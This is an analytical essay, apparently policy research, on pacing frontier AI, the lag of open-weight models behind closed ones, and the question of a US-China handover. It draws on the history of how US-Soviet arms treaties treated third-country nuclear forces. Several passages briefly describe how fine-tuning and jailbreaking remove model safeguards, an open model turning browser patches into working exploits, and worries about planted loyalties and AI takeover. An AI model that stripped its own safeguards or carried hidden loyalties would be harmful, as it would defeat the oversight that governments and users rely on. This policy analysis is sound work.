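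It is also somewhat unclear what Anthropic gave up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

Competitors impose a separate limit that the figure of 2 to 3 days barely reflects. If the leading company stopped completely, it could delay frontier progress by at most the length of its lead, because the next company would then catch up. Amodei's essay estimates some of these leads in the paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduces, and the remaining estimates come from Scher and colleagues.

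| Who stops | Who catches up | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US company | Another US company | Rarely more than a few months (Amodei) |
| All US companies | A Chinese company | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months (Amodei); about six months (Scher and colleagues) |
| The United States and China | A developer elsewhere | Likely a couple of years (Scher and colleagues) |

A real stop might lengthen each gap, because followers would have less to distil or steal. The AI Futures Project expects that even a slowdown in the United States alone would slow China for that reason.

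Restricting research achieves more than delaying a training run. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model to make future ones more capable for 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies Lifland's model to superintelligence and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The 60-day wait in the title is the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require.

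A wait adds up to a delay longer than a single wait because it recurs with every new model. The extra delay is small because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of compute that companies may use to make models more capable. In their example of a company today, that share is 64 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year. They still think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover.

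### Why companies ask for a slowdown and keep going

Leading developers say they would welcome a negotiated slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research, according to the Washington think tank IFP. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they understood their models better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge his suggested measure useful but open to gaming.

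AI development has continued meanwhile. In early November, METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

A company can sincerely want a rule and still race until the rule exists. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem. A company that continues takes the lead if its rivals slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't, so each does better by continuing, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that pacing therefore had to be "predictable, verifiable" and cover the whole frontier.

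Some critics doubt that AI companies' calls for a slowdown are sincere. In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

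The companies have asked for a slower pace, sincerely or not, but a handover would replace their main product with a joint successor. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A speed limit suits a leading company fairly well, since it can keep selling its current models and its rivals cannot easily overtake it.

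Companies that lobby for a speed limit are likely to lobby against a handover. MIRI thinks competition from non-party states would add to the pressure, because firms there could undercut those that had to pay for compliance. The two governments would probably have to offer their companies something in return, such as contracts to run the joint successor's data centres or the right to sell access to it.

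## What happens to open-weight models that are already public?

Even if a government closes a laboratory, it cannot take back model weights the laboratory has already published. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and anyone who downloaded them can copy them for almost nothing and keep the copies offline. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

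Users can also remove the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists two ways: fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new examples) and jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its rules).

Inspectors can confirm that destroying a missile leaves one fewer in the world, but if Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 in front of them, every other copy would still work. Closing the websites that distribute weights would not help much either. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, who study AI governance, point out in The Wire China that China bans Hugging Face, the largest such site in the West, yet 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. A country's models can therefore spread worldwide through a site its own government has blocked, though the figure does not measure how many people in China get around the ban.

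### How good the public models are

Outsiders would have at least the capabilities of the best open-weight model published before a handover, so the joint successor would need to be clearly more capable than that model to have any margin over them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trailed closed ones on 3 December. For each open model, he found the day a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

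The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind at launch.

Ergo's score matches Claude Fable 5's, which the US government shut down in June. Less than six months after Fable 5 appeared, anyone could download a model about as capable overall. Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on that skill alone. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months.

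Other measures of general ability give gaps of four months or more. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, from private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag of open models |
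|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | undated | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | undated | 8 to 10 months |

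The last two rows give reason to distrust the shortest estimates. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the wider gap on private tests suggests that open developers gain more from this than closed ones. Analyses also disagree about how the gap has changed over time. That analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, finds that it was widest, at nearly ten months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

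By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is probably an artefact of fitting a curve to a few models, especially as development at Anthropic has since sped up. With faster progress at the frontier, a three-month lag would also mean a larger gap in ability than it used to.

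All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, as Raschka acknowledges for his own. Two governments that could use those models would start a handover with a lead of more than 93 days. They could still lose it if they gave up ability to make the joint successor easier to check, since a cautious, heavily tested system might be no better than an open-weight model already downloaded in a country such as Singapore.

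### Who could stop new releases

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin lists Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, and recent versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. As a party to the handover, Beijing could stop most of the releases that raise the level of AI capability available to everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a US ban on American companies offering Chinese models would not be very effective, but a Chinese ban on producing them would be. Washington would also have to act, because Ergo is only about three months behind the leading Chinese model.

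It is unclear whether either government would want to restrict open-weight models. Loke and Casper write that these models are central to China's industrial strategy, partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter calling open weights an important part of the foundation for American AI. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish frontier weights, SiliconANGLE reports.

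Open-weight releases might also stop without a treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten, recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies probably wouldn't give away a model costing $10 billion in 2030.

Non-party states could continue to publish open-weight models. In Switzerland, a public consortium has released a national model with its weights, data and training code, which is more than the big companies offer. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. The Swiss model is not competitive with Moonshot's Kimi. But according to the newsletter Interconnects, Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources, so a determined government elsewhere might not need a frontier laboratory's budget to replace Moonshot as the main publisher of open-weight models.

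### What a few chips can do

To run a model, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, although it uses only about 104 billion of them to produce each token, or fragment of text. A server with eight AMD MI355X chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and some working space. Eight chips are the minimum, but according to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more, closely linked, to run K3 efficiently.

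Astral Codex Ten puts the price of an H100, an older AI chip, at $40,000. If the newer chips cost about the same, the small server's chips would cost about $320,000, which a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford. Inspectors would struggle to find such a server. Epoch AI's estimates for China imply that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents. An agreement that tracked 99 percent of them would miss 200,000, enough for thousands of these servers.

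Someone with a server like that could use K3 for ordinary work, fine-tune it, or have it generate training data for a smaller model. This kind of distillation doesn't require access to an American company's service, so no company could notice it and cut the user off. Small models are useful, too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from a year earlier or less.

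In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of how attackers could use a public model. Its researchers gave GLM 5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce, and none of the work required a large cluster.

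An outsider needs only a few chips to run a capable assistant or a dangerous tool, but producing a stronger model is much harder, and so is running a workforce of copies large enough to compete with the two powers. If one eight-chip server can keep 100 copies of K3 working at once, which is a guess, a million copies would need 80,000 chips. That is not far short of one of the EU's planned gigafactories, and a site of that size would use a lot of electricity and be difficult to hide.

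An outsider could try to avoid building a large site by spreading one training run over many small ones. This is difficult because chips training a model together have to keep exchanging results, and the links between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on phones and ordinary computers would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. According to Astral Codex Ten, a state might barely manage this but could not keep it secret.

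Those estimates make a hidden frontier run look unlikely for now. They are weaker evidence about an organiser with a few thousand AI chips in each of a dozen friendly countries, because 0.1 percent is only the most anyone has achieved so far, and the companies with the most chips have had little reason to train across distant sites.

### How better algorithms raise the floor

A treaty can freeze the number of chips an outsider has, but better software would keep increasing what those chips can do. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In the 16-bit format common for model weights, they would fill 5.6 terabytes and need about 20 of AMD's chips. Moonshot released most of the parameters in a 4-bit format, so eight chips are enough.

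According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30 percent a year, while the price of AI output falls 98 percent, or about fortyfold. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and the remaining factor of nearly 30 comes from better software, better models and thinner profit margins. Someone limited to 2026 weights would get only some of this gain, because much of it probably comes from new small models that match old large ones.

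Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for training. Scher and colleagues estimate a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a network of computers that can manage 0.1 percent of today's frontier training run could match today's frontier in a little over six years without adding chips. If algorithms improved only 12 percent a year, it would take about 60 years. An outsider who starts from published weights would need less time in either case, because the compute-intensive first stage of training is already done.

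Algorithmic discoveries, like published weights, are hard to take back. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by members of the AI Futures Project, argues for limiting research on algorithms because nobody can wipe a method from everyone's memory and methods tend to leak to covert projects. Designing a joint successor would take a great deal of research, and a leaked method could make the public models, or the next ones built from them, more capable.

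### The dispute over a ban

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make AI research public. Although research would be public, the deal would ban new open-weight models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would stop letting big companies train them after 2030, but nobody would hunt for existing copies. The plan therefore accepts the capabilities that are already public by then and tries to prevent the release of more capable open-weight models.

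The main argument for banning open-weight models is misuse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the US government allowed Claude Fable back on the market only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards against hacking and terrorism, and no company can add safeguards to a model that others have already downloaded. The AI Futures Project says that training a finished model to stop refusing requests takes far less compute than building a model from published research. Open algorithms would let any company with enough chips catch up, but would help a small covert project less than open weights would.

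Some critics object that the ban would leave people with no private way to use good AI. Under Plan A, governments could inspect the data centres where nearly all models run, and in principle read what users type. One critic calculates that the plan sets aside only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services guaranteed to keep no record of conversations. Defenders reply that few people run models on their own machines, and that governments can already demand records from cloud companies. But standing access to the hardware could let governments read conversations without the reason they usually need to demand particular records. The critic also argues that open models, like strong encryption, make even people who never use them safer, because they have the option.

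The other worry is that banning open weights could concentrate power. Astral Codex Ten, which supports the plan, concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban but drop the rule that companies must publish their research, leaving the public with neither the weights nor the methods. Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, thinks it is misleading to call a plan that bans open weights the more open option.

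Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told a critic that the plan would still work without the ban and with far more private use of AI. He would still prefer it to the other proposals so far. In the same discussion, a Plan A co-author accepted that without a ban terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, though defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. So the ban would reduce misuse, but the deal depends on knowing where the chips are.

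That concession may not carry over to a handover. Under Plan A, many companies in several countries keep strong models, so improving open models would not leave the two powers behind. In a staged handover, the two powers would be retiring their national systems, and new open models that kept appearing could overtake the systems they could still use.

### Whether open weights make rivals easier to check

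Loke and Casper see open models as a promising place for the two countries to start cooperating. Researchers anywhere can download the weights and test whether they meet an agreed standard, so neither government has to build special inspection equipment or rely on what the other chooses to show, as it would with closed models.

This works well for questions that testing can settle, such as whether a model helps with hacking, but less well for hidden loyalties. In its reply to Krier, the AI Futures Project argues that training code and data are much easier to audit than weights, which it calls an uninterpretable pile of numbers for now. A commenter replied that for today's models he would rather have the weights, because researchers have more techniques for examining them. One of the plan's authors then corrected the original claim, saying that most of the training data would sit in a closed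 database that only AIs could fully audit.

Two governments worried about a planted loyalty in a joint successor would presumably want to inspect its weights, code and data. They could give all of these to each other's inspectors without publishing any. Publishing them would let other countries check the system too, but those countries could also fine-tune their copies until they no longer enforced the treaty.

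## How did US-Soviet treaties deal with British, French and Chinese nuclear forces?

US-Soviet arms control offers a precedent for Washington and Beijing negotiating limits while other countries keep building. Between 1972 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed five agreements that limited their missiles or missile defences. Britain, France and China were developing nuclear forces throughout that period, and none of the agreements limited their weapons.

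British, French and Chinese nuclear forces mattered much more to Moscow than to Washington. Britain and France were American allies and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, so all three aimed weapons at Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had no nuclear-armed ally. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to be allowed extra weapons to offset the British and French ones, and American negotiators refused each time.

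### SALT I: a claim that Washington rejected

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and the two delegations soon disagreed about which weapons were strategic. Soviet negotiators wanted to count any weapon that could hit the other superpower's territory. That definition included American bombers in West Germany and British missile submarines, and excluded Soviet missiles that could reach Paris but not New York.

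Moscow also suspected that Washington would evade any limits by passing the restricted weapons to its allies. *Arms control and British and French nuclear forces*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Schroeder, 1987), lists the evidence Soviet diplomats offered. The United States had proposed putting ballistic missiles in West Germany in 1957, later promoted a nuclear force shared among NATO countries, and sold Polaris submarine missiles to Britain. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied that third-country forces were outside the scope of the talks. He also warned President Nixon that Moscow could use the issue to divide the United States from its allies.

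In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers with separate, unequal ceilings for submarines. Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains that each side could reach its ceiling only by scrapping older launchers. The text of the agreement does not mention Britain or France.

Nine days before SALT I was signed, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, accepted that the United States and its NATO allies would together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, including 41 American submarines with 656 launchers. If the allies went beyond the submarines they had in service or under construction, he said, the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase. NTI's *SALT I* reproduces his statement with the agreement. His figures leave nine allied submarines with 144 launchers, which fits four British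 and five French submarines with 16 missiles each, though France had yet to build some of its five.

| | Submarines | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| American ceiling | 44 | 710 |
| Soviet ceiling | 62 | 950 |
| Britain and France, as Semenov counted them | 9 | 144 |

Adding the allied launchers to the full American allowance would have brought the Western total to 854, which is 96 below the Soviet ceiling. Semenov still said that the agreement only partly made up for the imbalance. American submarines could use bases in Scotland and Spain, close to Soviet territory, and he wanted later talks to remove those bases.

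Smith answered on 24 May that the United States did not accept "the validity of the considerations" in the statement. Semenov repeated his claim on 26 May, the day of the signing, and Smith rejected it again.

Semenov was in effect claiming an escalator clause, a right to exceed the limits if a non-party built up its forces, although the United States had not agreed to one. His statement did not legally bind Washington, but it signalled what might make Moscow withdraw, which the agreement allowed either side to do on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. American negotiators made a similar unilateral statement that week, declaring that they would regard Soviet deployment of mobile land-based missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Neither government had to test the claim about submarines, because France did not bring the tenth allied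 submarine into service until 1985, eight years after the freeze was due to end.

Historians disagree about whether the higher Soviet ceiling was a tacit form of compensation. Schroeder reports that the analyst Eric Grove thought it was, but she points out that Washington had another reason to accept it. The Soviet Union was building submarines quickly, and the next American submarine missile would not be ready until after the agreement expired, so an unequal freeze was better than none. The United States also had more long-range bombers. The Senate insisted that future treaties set equal limits, which made any such concession much harder to repeat openly.

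### The ABM Treaty and SALT II: limits on helping allies

On the same day in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to 200 interceptors at two sites. In Article IX they promised not to transfer missile defence systems or components to other states, and an agreed statement extended the ban to blueprints. The American delegation stated for the record that the ban set no precedent for offensive weapons. Britain depended on American submarine missiles, and Washington did not want to give Moscow a veto over their replacement.

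The ABM Treaty also considerably benefited Britain, France and China, because the nationwide defences that the United States and the Soviet Union gave up could also have been used against their missiles. Britain's 64 submarine missiles could deter the Soviet Union only if enough of them could get past its defences. Even the limited system around Moscow worried the British government, which spent years developing a new warhead package called Chevaline to penetrate it. The United States had originally justified its own thin missile defence in 1967 as protection against China.

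SALT II, the successor to the Interim Agreement, took until 1979 to negotiate. President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, struck the decisive bargain at Vladivostok in November 1974. They agreed that each country could have a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and that up to 1,320 launchers on each side could carry missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Brezhnev dropped his demands about British and French forces and American aircraft in Europe, and Ford gave up trying to cut the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried American planners. SALT II allowed the Soviet Union 308 launchers for those missiles and the United States none.

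The journalist Strobe Talbott wrote that the Soviet side regarded the heavy missiles as its compensation for the British and French arsenals, but Schroeder, who cites him, notes that he gave no source. Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, denied at the time that there had been any compensation, though his private view was more sympathetic to Moscow. Zubenko (2025), in *Beyond the Bilateral*, a report from the PIR Center in Moscow, quotes his memorandum telling Ford that British and French submarine missiles were "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them." Zubenko adds that the Soviet Union took both arsenals into account when it decided what ceilings it could accept.

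These accounts are compatible. If Moscow wanted extra weapons to offset British and French forces, a high ceiling that applied equally to the United States and the Soviet Union could allow them. The American government could truthfully say it had conceded nothing, and Soviet leaders could tell themselves that they had kept enough weapons for all their opponents. Because the ceiling was so high, at 2,400 launchers each, it did little to reduce either arsenal.

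SALT II also included a non-circumvention clause, Article XII, in which each country promised not to evade the treaty "through any other state or states" or in any other way. Moscow had wanted an explicit ban on arms transfers. Washington refused, and told its NATO allies that the clause would not affect existing cooperation or prevent the modernisation of their forces. A year after the signing, Britain chose the American Trident missile to replace Polaris. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, though both powers said they would keep to its limits, and the Trident sale went ahead.

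Soviet pressure over transfers may have had more effect informally. Zubenko reports that American officials became more cautious about giving technical help during SALT. When the French navy asked Britain for advice on living conditions aboard missile submarines, Washington blocked the reply. Britain and France responded by exploring closer cooperation, and in 1973 they seriously considered building a missile together. They dropped the idea because of cost, existing commitments and politics, but the episode suggests that pressure on a patron can push its clients to rely on one another.

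### The INF talks: a demand for compensation

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, enough to cover Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles there from late 1983 (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles). In the meantime, Washington would negotiate with Moscow over limits on both sides' weapons. Formal talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) began in November 1981. President Reagan opened with the zero option, under which he would cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles.

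In SALT, Soviet negotiators had called the British and French forces strategic, but they now described the same submarines and missiles as part of an existing European balance that new American missiles would upset. They first proposed that the Soviet Union and NATO each keep 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, then deducted 255 from NATO's allowance for Britain and France, which left the United States with 45.

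Yuri Andropov, who had just succeeded Brezhnev, made a simpler offer in December 1982. The Soviet Union would keep 162 medium-range missiles in Europe, the same number it attributed to Britain and France, and the United States would deploy none. The figure matches the total of 64 British and 80 French submarine missiles and 18 French missiles in silos. Zubenko puts the existing SS-20 force in Europe at 243, so the Soviet Union would have had to remove 81 of them, as well as its older missiles. Andropov at first proposed moving the surplus SS-20s east of the Urals, from where they could have been brought back. In August 1983 he offered to destroy them instead.

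In May 1983, Andropov switched from counting missiles to counting warheads. Schroeder puts the British and French total at 434 warheads, which would have allowed the Soviet Union 145 SS-20s with 435 warheads, 17 fewer missiles than under the missile count.

| Soviet proposal | Soviet forces in Europe | American forces in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 300 missiles and aircraft | 45 missiles and aircraft |
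| December 1982 | 162 missiles | no new missiles |
| May 1983 | 145 SS-20s, with 435 warheads | no new missiles |
| October 1986, at Reykjavik | no intermediate-range missiles | no intermediate-range missiles |

The warhead offer shows how hard it is to set the size of compensation. The basis for the figure of 434 is unclear. Schroeder counts 128 warheads on British submarines and 80 on French ones in 1983, which comes to 226 with the 18 silo missiles. Matching would also have been open-ended because both countries were modernising. Schroeder gives planned totals for the 1990s of 512 British and 592 French submarine warheads. If the Soviet Union had been entitled to match all 1,104, it could have deployed 368 SS-20s, about 50% more than it already had in Europe.

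### Why Washington, London and Paris refused

The two governments argued about numbers because they disagreed about what equality meant. Soviet writers appealed to a principle of "equal security", under which the Soviet Union was entitled to match all its nuclear opponents combined. If it matched only the United States, it would be weaker than the United States, Britain and France together, but if it matched all three, it would be stronger than the United States alone. No set of numbers could satisfy both governments as long as Britain and France had nuclear weapons.

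The American government added that it did not control when its allies fired their missiles and had no authority to bargain them away. One of Reagan's five conditions for a deal was that the Soviet Union get no compensation for those missiles. Andropov's offers would also have left the Soviet Union with well over a hundred SS-20s facing Western Europe and the United States with no comparable missiles there. That might have been acceptable if British and French missiles protected West Germany, but neither government promised that they would. Roy Dean, a former British official, wrote that Britain had never pretended its deterrent could do so.

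The Soviet Union had a reasonable case for counting British missiles in the talks on intermediate-range weapons. A British warhead would do the same damage to Moscow whoever ordered the launch, and Britain formally assigned its submarines to NATO, with American planners allocating their targets. The British government replied that its missiles were strategic and so did not belong in those talks. But by Zubenko's figures, Polaris had a range of about 4,600 kilometres, less than that of the SS-20, a Soviet missile that the talks covered.

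*The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*, by Barton, cites British archival files in which the defence official Michael Quinlan admitted in July 1981 that Britain's interest in keeping its forces out of the talks was probably "stronger than our logical case for it." Two months later the American diplomat Lawrence Eagleburger promised the allies that the United States would neither include British and French forces in the talks nor compensate the Soviet Union for them. Barton argues that, in return, Britain publicly supported the zero option. Privately it disliked the idea because it thought NATO needed the new American missiles even if every SS-20 disappeared.

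Britain also considered its force too small to cut. It had four missile submarines and could not keep them all at sea at once, so losing even one might have left it with no assured way to retaliate. France objected in principle to two superpowers setting limits for others, and it could point out that, unlike Britain, it did not depend on American missiles. Both governments said they might join arms control later if the superpowers first made deep cuts in their own arsenals and kept missile defences limited. France also wanted progress on conventional and chemical weapons.

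### Why Moscow dropped the demand

One informal deal suggests that Soviet negotiators never regarded compensation for British and French forces as essential. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a package during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, the Soviet ones carrying 225 ballistic missile warheads and the American ones 300 slower cruise missiles. The United States would not deploy its Pershing II ballistic missiles there. The package made no allowance for British and French forces, though Moscow could have seen its monopoly on ballistic missiles as compensation. Both governments rejected the package.

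In November 1983 Kvitsinsky privately suggested that each side cut 572 warheads, which would have meant no American deployment, and leave the question of British and French forces until later. He afterwards said the idea had been Nitze's. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November as the first American missiles arrived.

In October 1985, Gorbachev proposed talks with France and Britain, separate from the US-Soviet negotiations in Geneva. He thought they would produce a faster agreement on medium-range missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Neither country accepted. In January 1986 he published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. According to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), a collection of historians' essays, the plan had three stages. In the first, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove their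 medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join in the second stage, from 1990, by freezing their arsenals. Gorbachev also wanted the United States to stop the transfer of Trident missiles to Britain.

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to eliminate both sides' intermediate-range missiles in Europe without compensation for British and French forces. The summit collapsed over Reagan's plans for missile defence, and Soviet spokesmen revived their old conditions. On 28 February 1987, Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on these missiles separately and without delay. Two days later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, confirmed that this meant dropping the British and French issue, but added that London and Paris would eventually have to join the disarmament process.

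The National Security Archive has published notes of a Politburo meeting held two days before the announcement. In them, the defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, reminded his colleagues about the French and British missiles, and Gorbachev told Sokolov he was losing the political perspective. "There will be no war with Britain or France," Gorbachev said, and removing the medium-range missiles would change nothing in that respect. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze wanted a decision because the Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing, and he thought it needed to do something to restore trust.

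The Soviet Union probably dropped its demand for compensation mainly because of the Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about 15 minutes. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the INF Treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". Before 1983 the demand could help to prevent the American deployment, since counting British and French missiles in the balance left no room for new American ones. Once the American missiles were in place, the demand was an obstacle to removing them.

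Schroeder, a US Navy lieutenant writing before the Soviet archives opened, thought Moscow had raised the issue of British and French forces mainly as a tactic to stop the US missile deployment and divide NATO. Zubenko, writing in Moscow nearly four decades later, also concludes that the Soviet Union probably used the issue as leverage. Their agreement is some evidence for this view because they come from opposite sides, but Sokolov's objection suggests that at least part of the Soviet military took the British and French missiles seriously. Moscow may have been worried about those forces, but less worried than it was about Pershing IIs.

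Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

### Promises made outside the treaty

West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles nearly blocked the agreement because West Germany owned them while the United States controlled their nuclear warheads. The Pershing IA was an older type with a range of about 740 kilometres. Moscow saw the missiles as American weapons that would survive the treaty. Washington insisted that a two-power treaty could not dispose of an ally's missiles.

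Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the matter on 26 August 1987 by declaring that West Germany would dismantle the missiles without replacing them once the two superpowers had eliminated theirs. This gave the Soviet Union the outcome it wanted while the United States kept to its principle of not negotiating on behalf of others. Schroeder speculates that Kohl partly feared appearing to obstruct a historic agreement. West Germany had no separate treaty with Moscow on the missiles, but it kept its promise, and they were gone by 1991.

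Kohl's method worked because the missiles were old and few, he depended on the United States for their warheads, and his voters wanted the treaty. Britain and France had none of those reasons to make a similar promise about their submarines.

The treaty also needed third states to cooperate on inspection, because most of the American missiles were in other countries. In Hansard (1987), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Foreign Office minister David Mellor told an MP that Britain expected to sign an agreement with the United States on inspections and another with the Soviet Union to protect British sovereignty. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to let Soviet inspectors in. They were not parties to the treaty and accepted no limits on their own weapons, but the two powers could not have verified it without them.

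### China and the missiles in Asia

When SALT began, Soviet negotiators seemed more worried about China than about Britain or France. The Soviet Union and China had fought on their border that year. Schroeder describes Soviet proposals that the superpowers act together against "provocative attacks" by a third country, meaning attacks that might drag them both into a nuclear war. Such an agreement would have looked like an alliance against Beijing, which Nixon was about to court, and the United States declined. In 1973 the two countries signed a milder agreement, promising to consult each other urgently if a nuclear war seemed likely, including one that involved other states.

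Moscow could not sensibly ask Washington for compensation for China's nuclear forces, because China was not an American ally. In 1979 Brezhnev told President Carter that the next round of talks would have to include the other nuclear powers. Carter later asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, whether the demand was serious. He offered to be responsible for France and Britain if Gromyko would be responsible for China, and Gromyko threw up his hands in mock horror.

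The Soviet Union therefore kept missiles in Asia as its own margin against China. Nitze and Kvitsinsky's 1982 package would have frozen the SS-20 launchers there at about 90. At Reykjavik Gorbachev still wanted 100 warheads in Soviet Asia, matched by 100 in the United States.

In July 1987 Gorbachev also gave up the intermediate-range missiles he had planned to keep in Asia. A worldwide ban was easier to verify than a regional one, since any SS-20 an inspector found would be a violation. It also removed the risk that Moscow could move missiles from Asia back to Europe. The Soviet Union gave up its ground-based intermediate-range missiles while China kept its own, several types of which could reach Soviet territory. The Soviet Union still had thousands of longer-range warheads that could be aimed at China. Decades later, American and Russian concern about Chinese missiles contributed to the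 end of the INF Treaty.

### START I: an exception for Britain

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, was the first to make deep cuts in long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted by the treaty's rules. Moscow had put off the question of British and French forces until these talks, yet it accepted equal ceilings with the United States and no limits on Britain or France.

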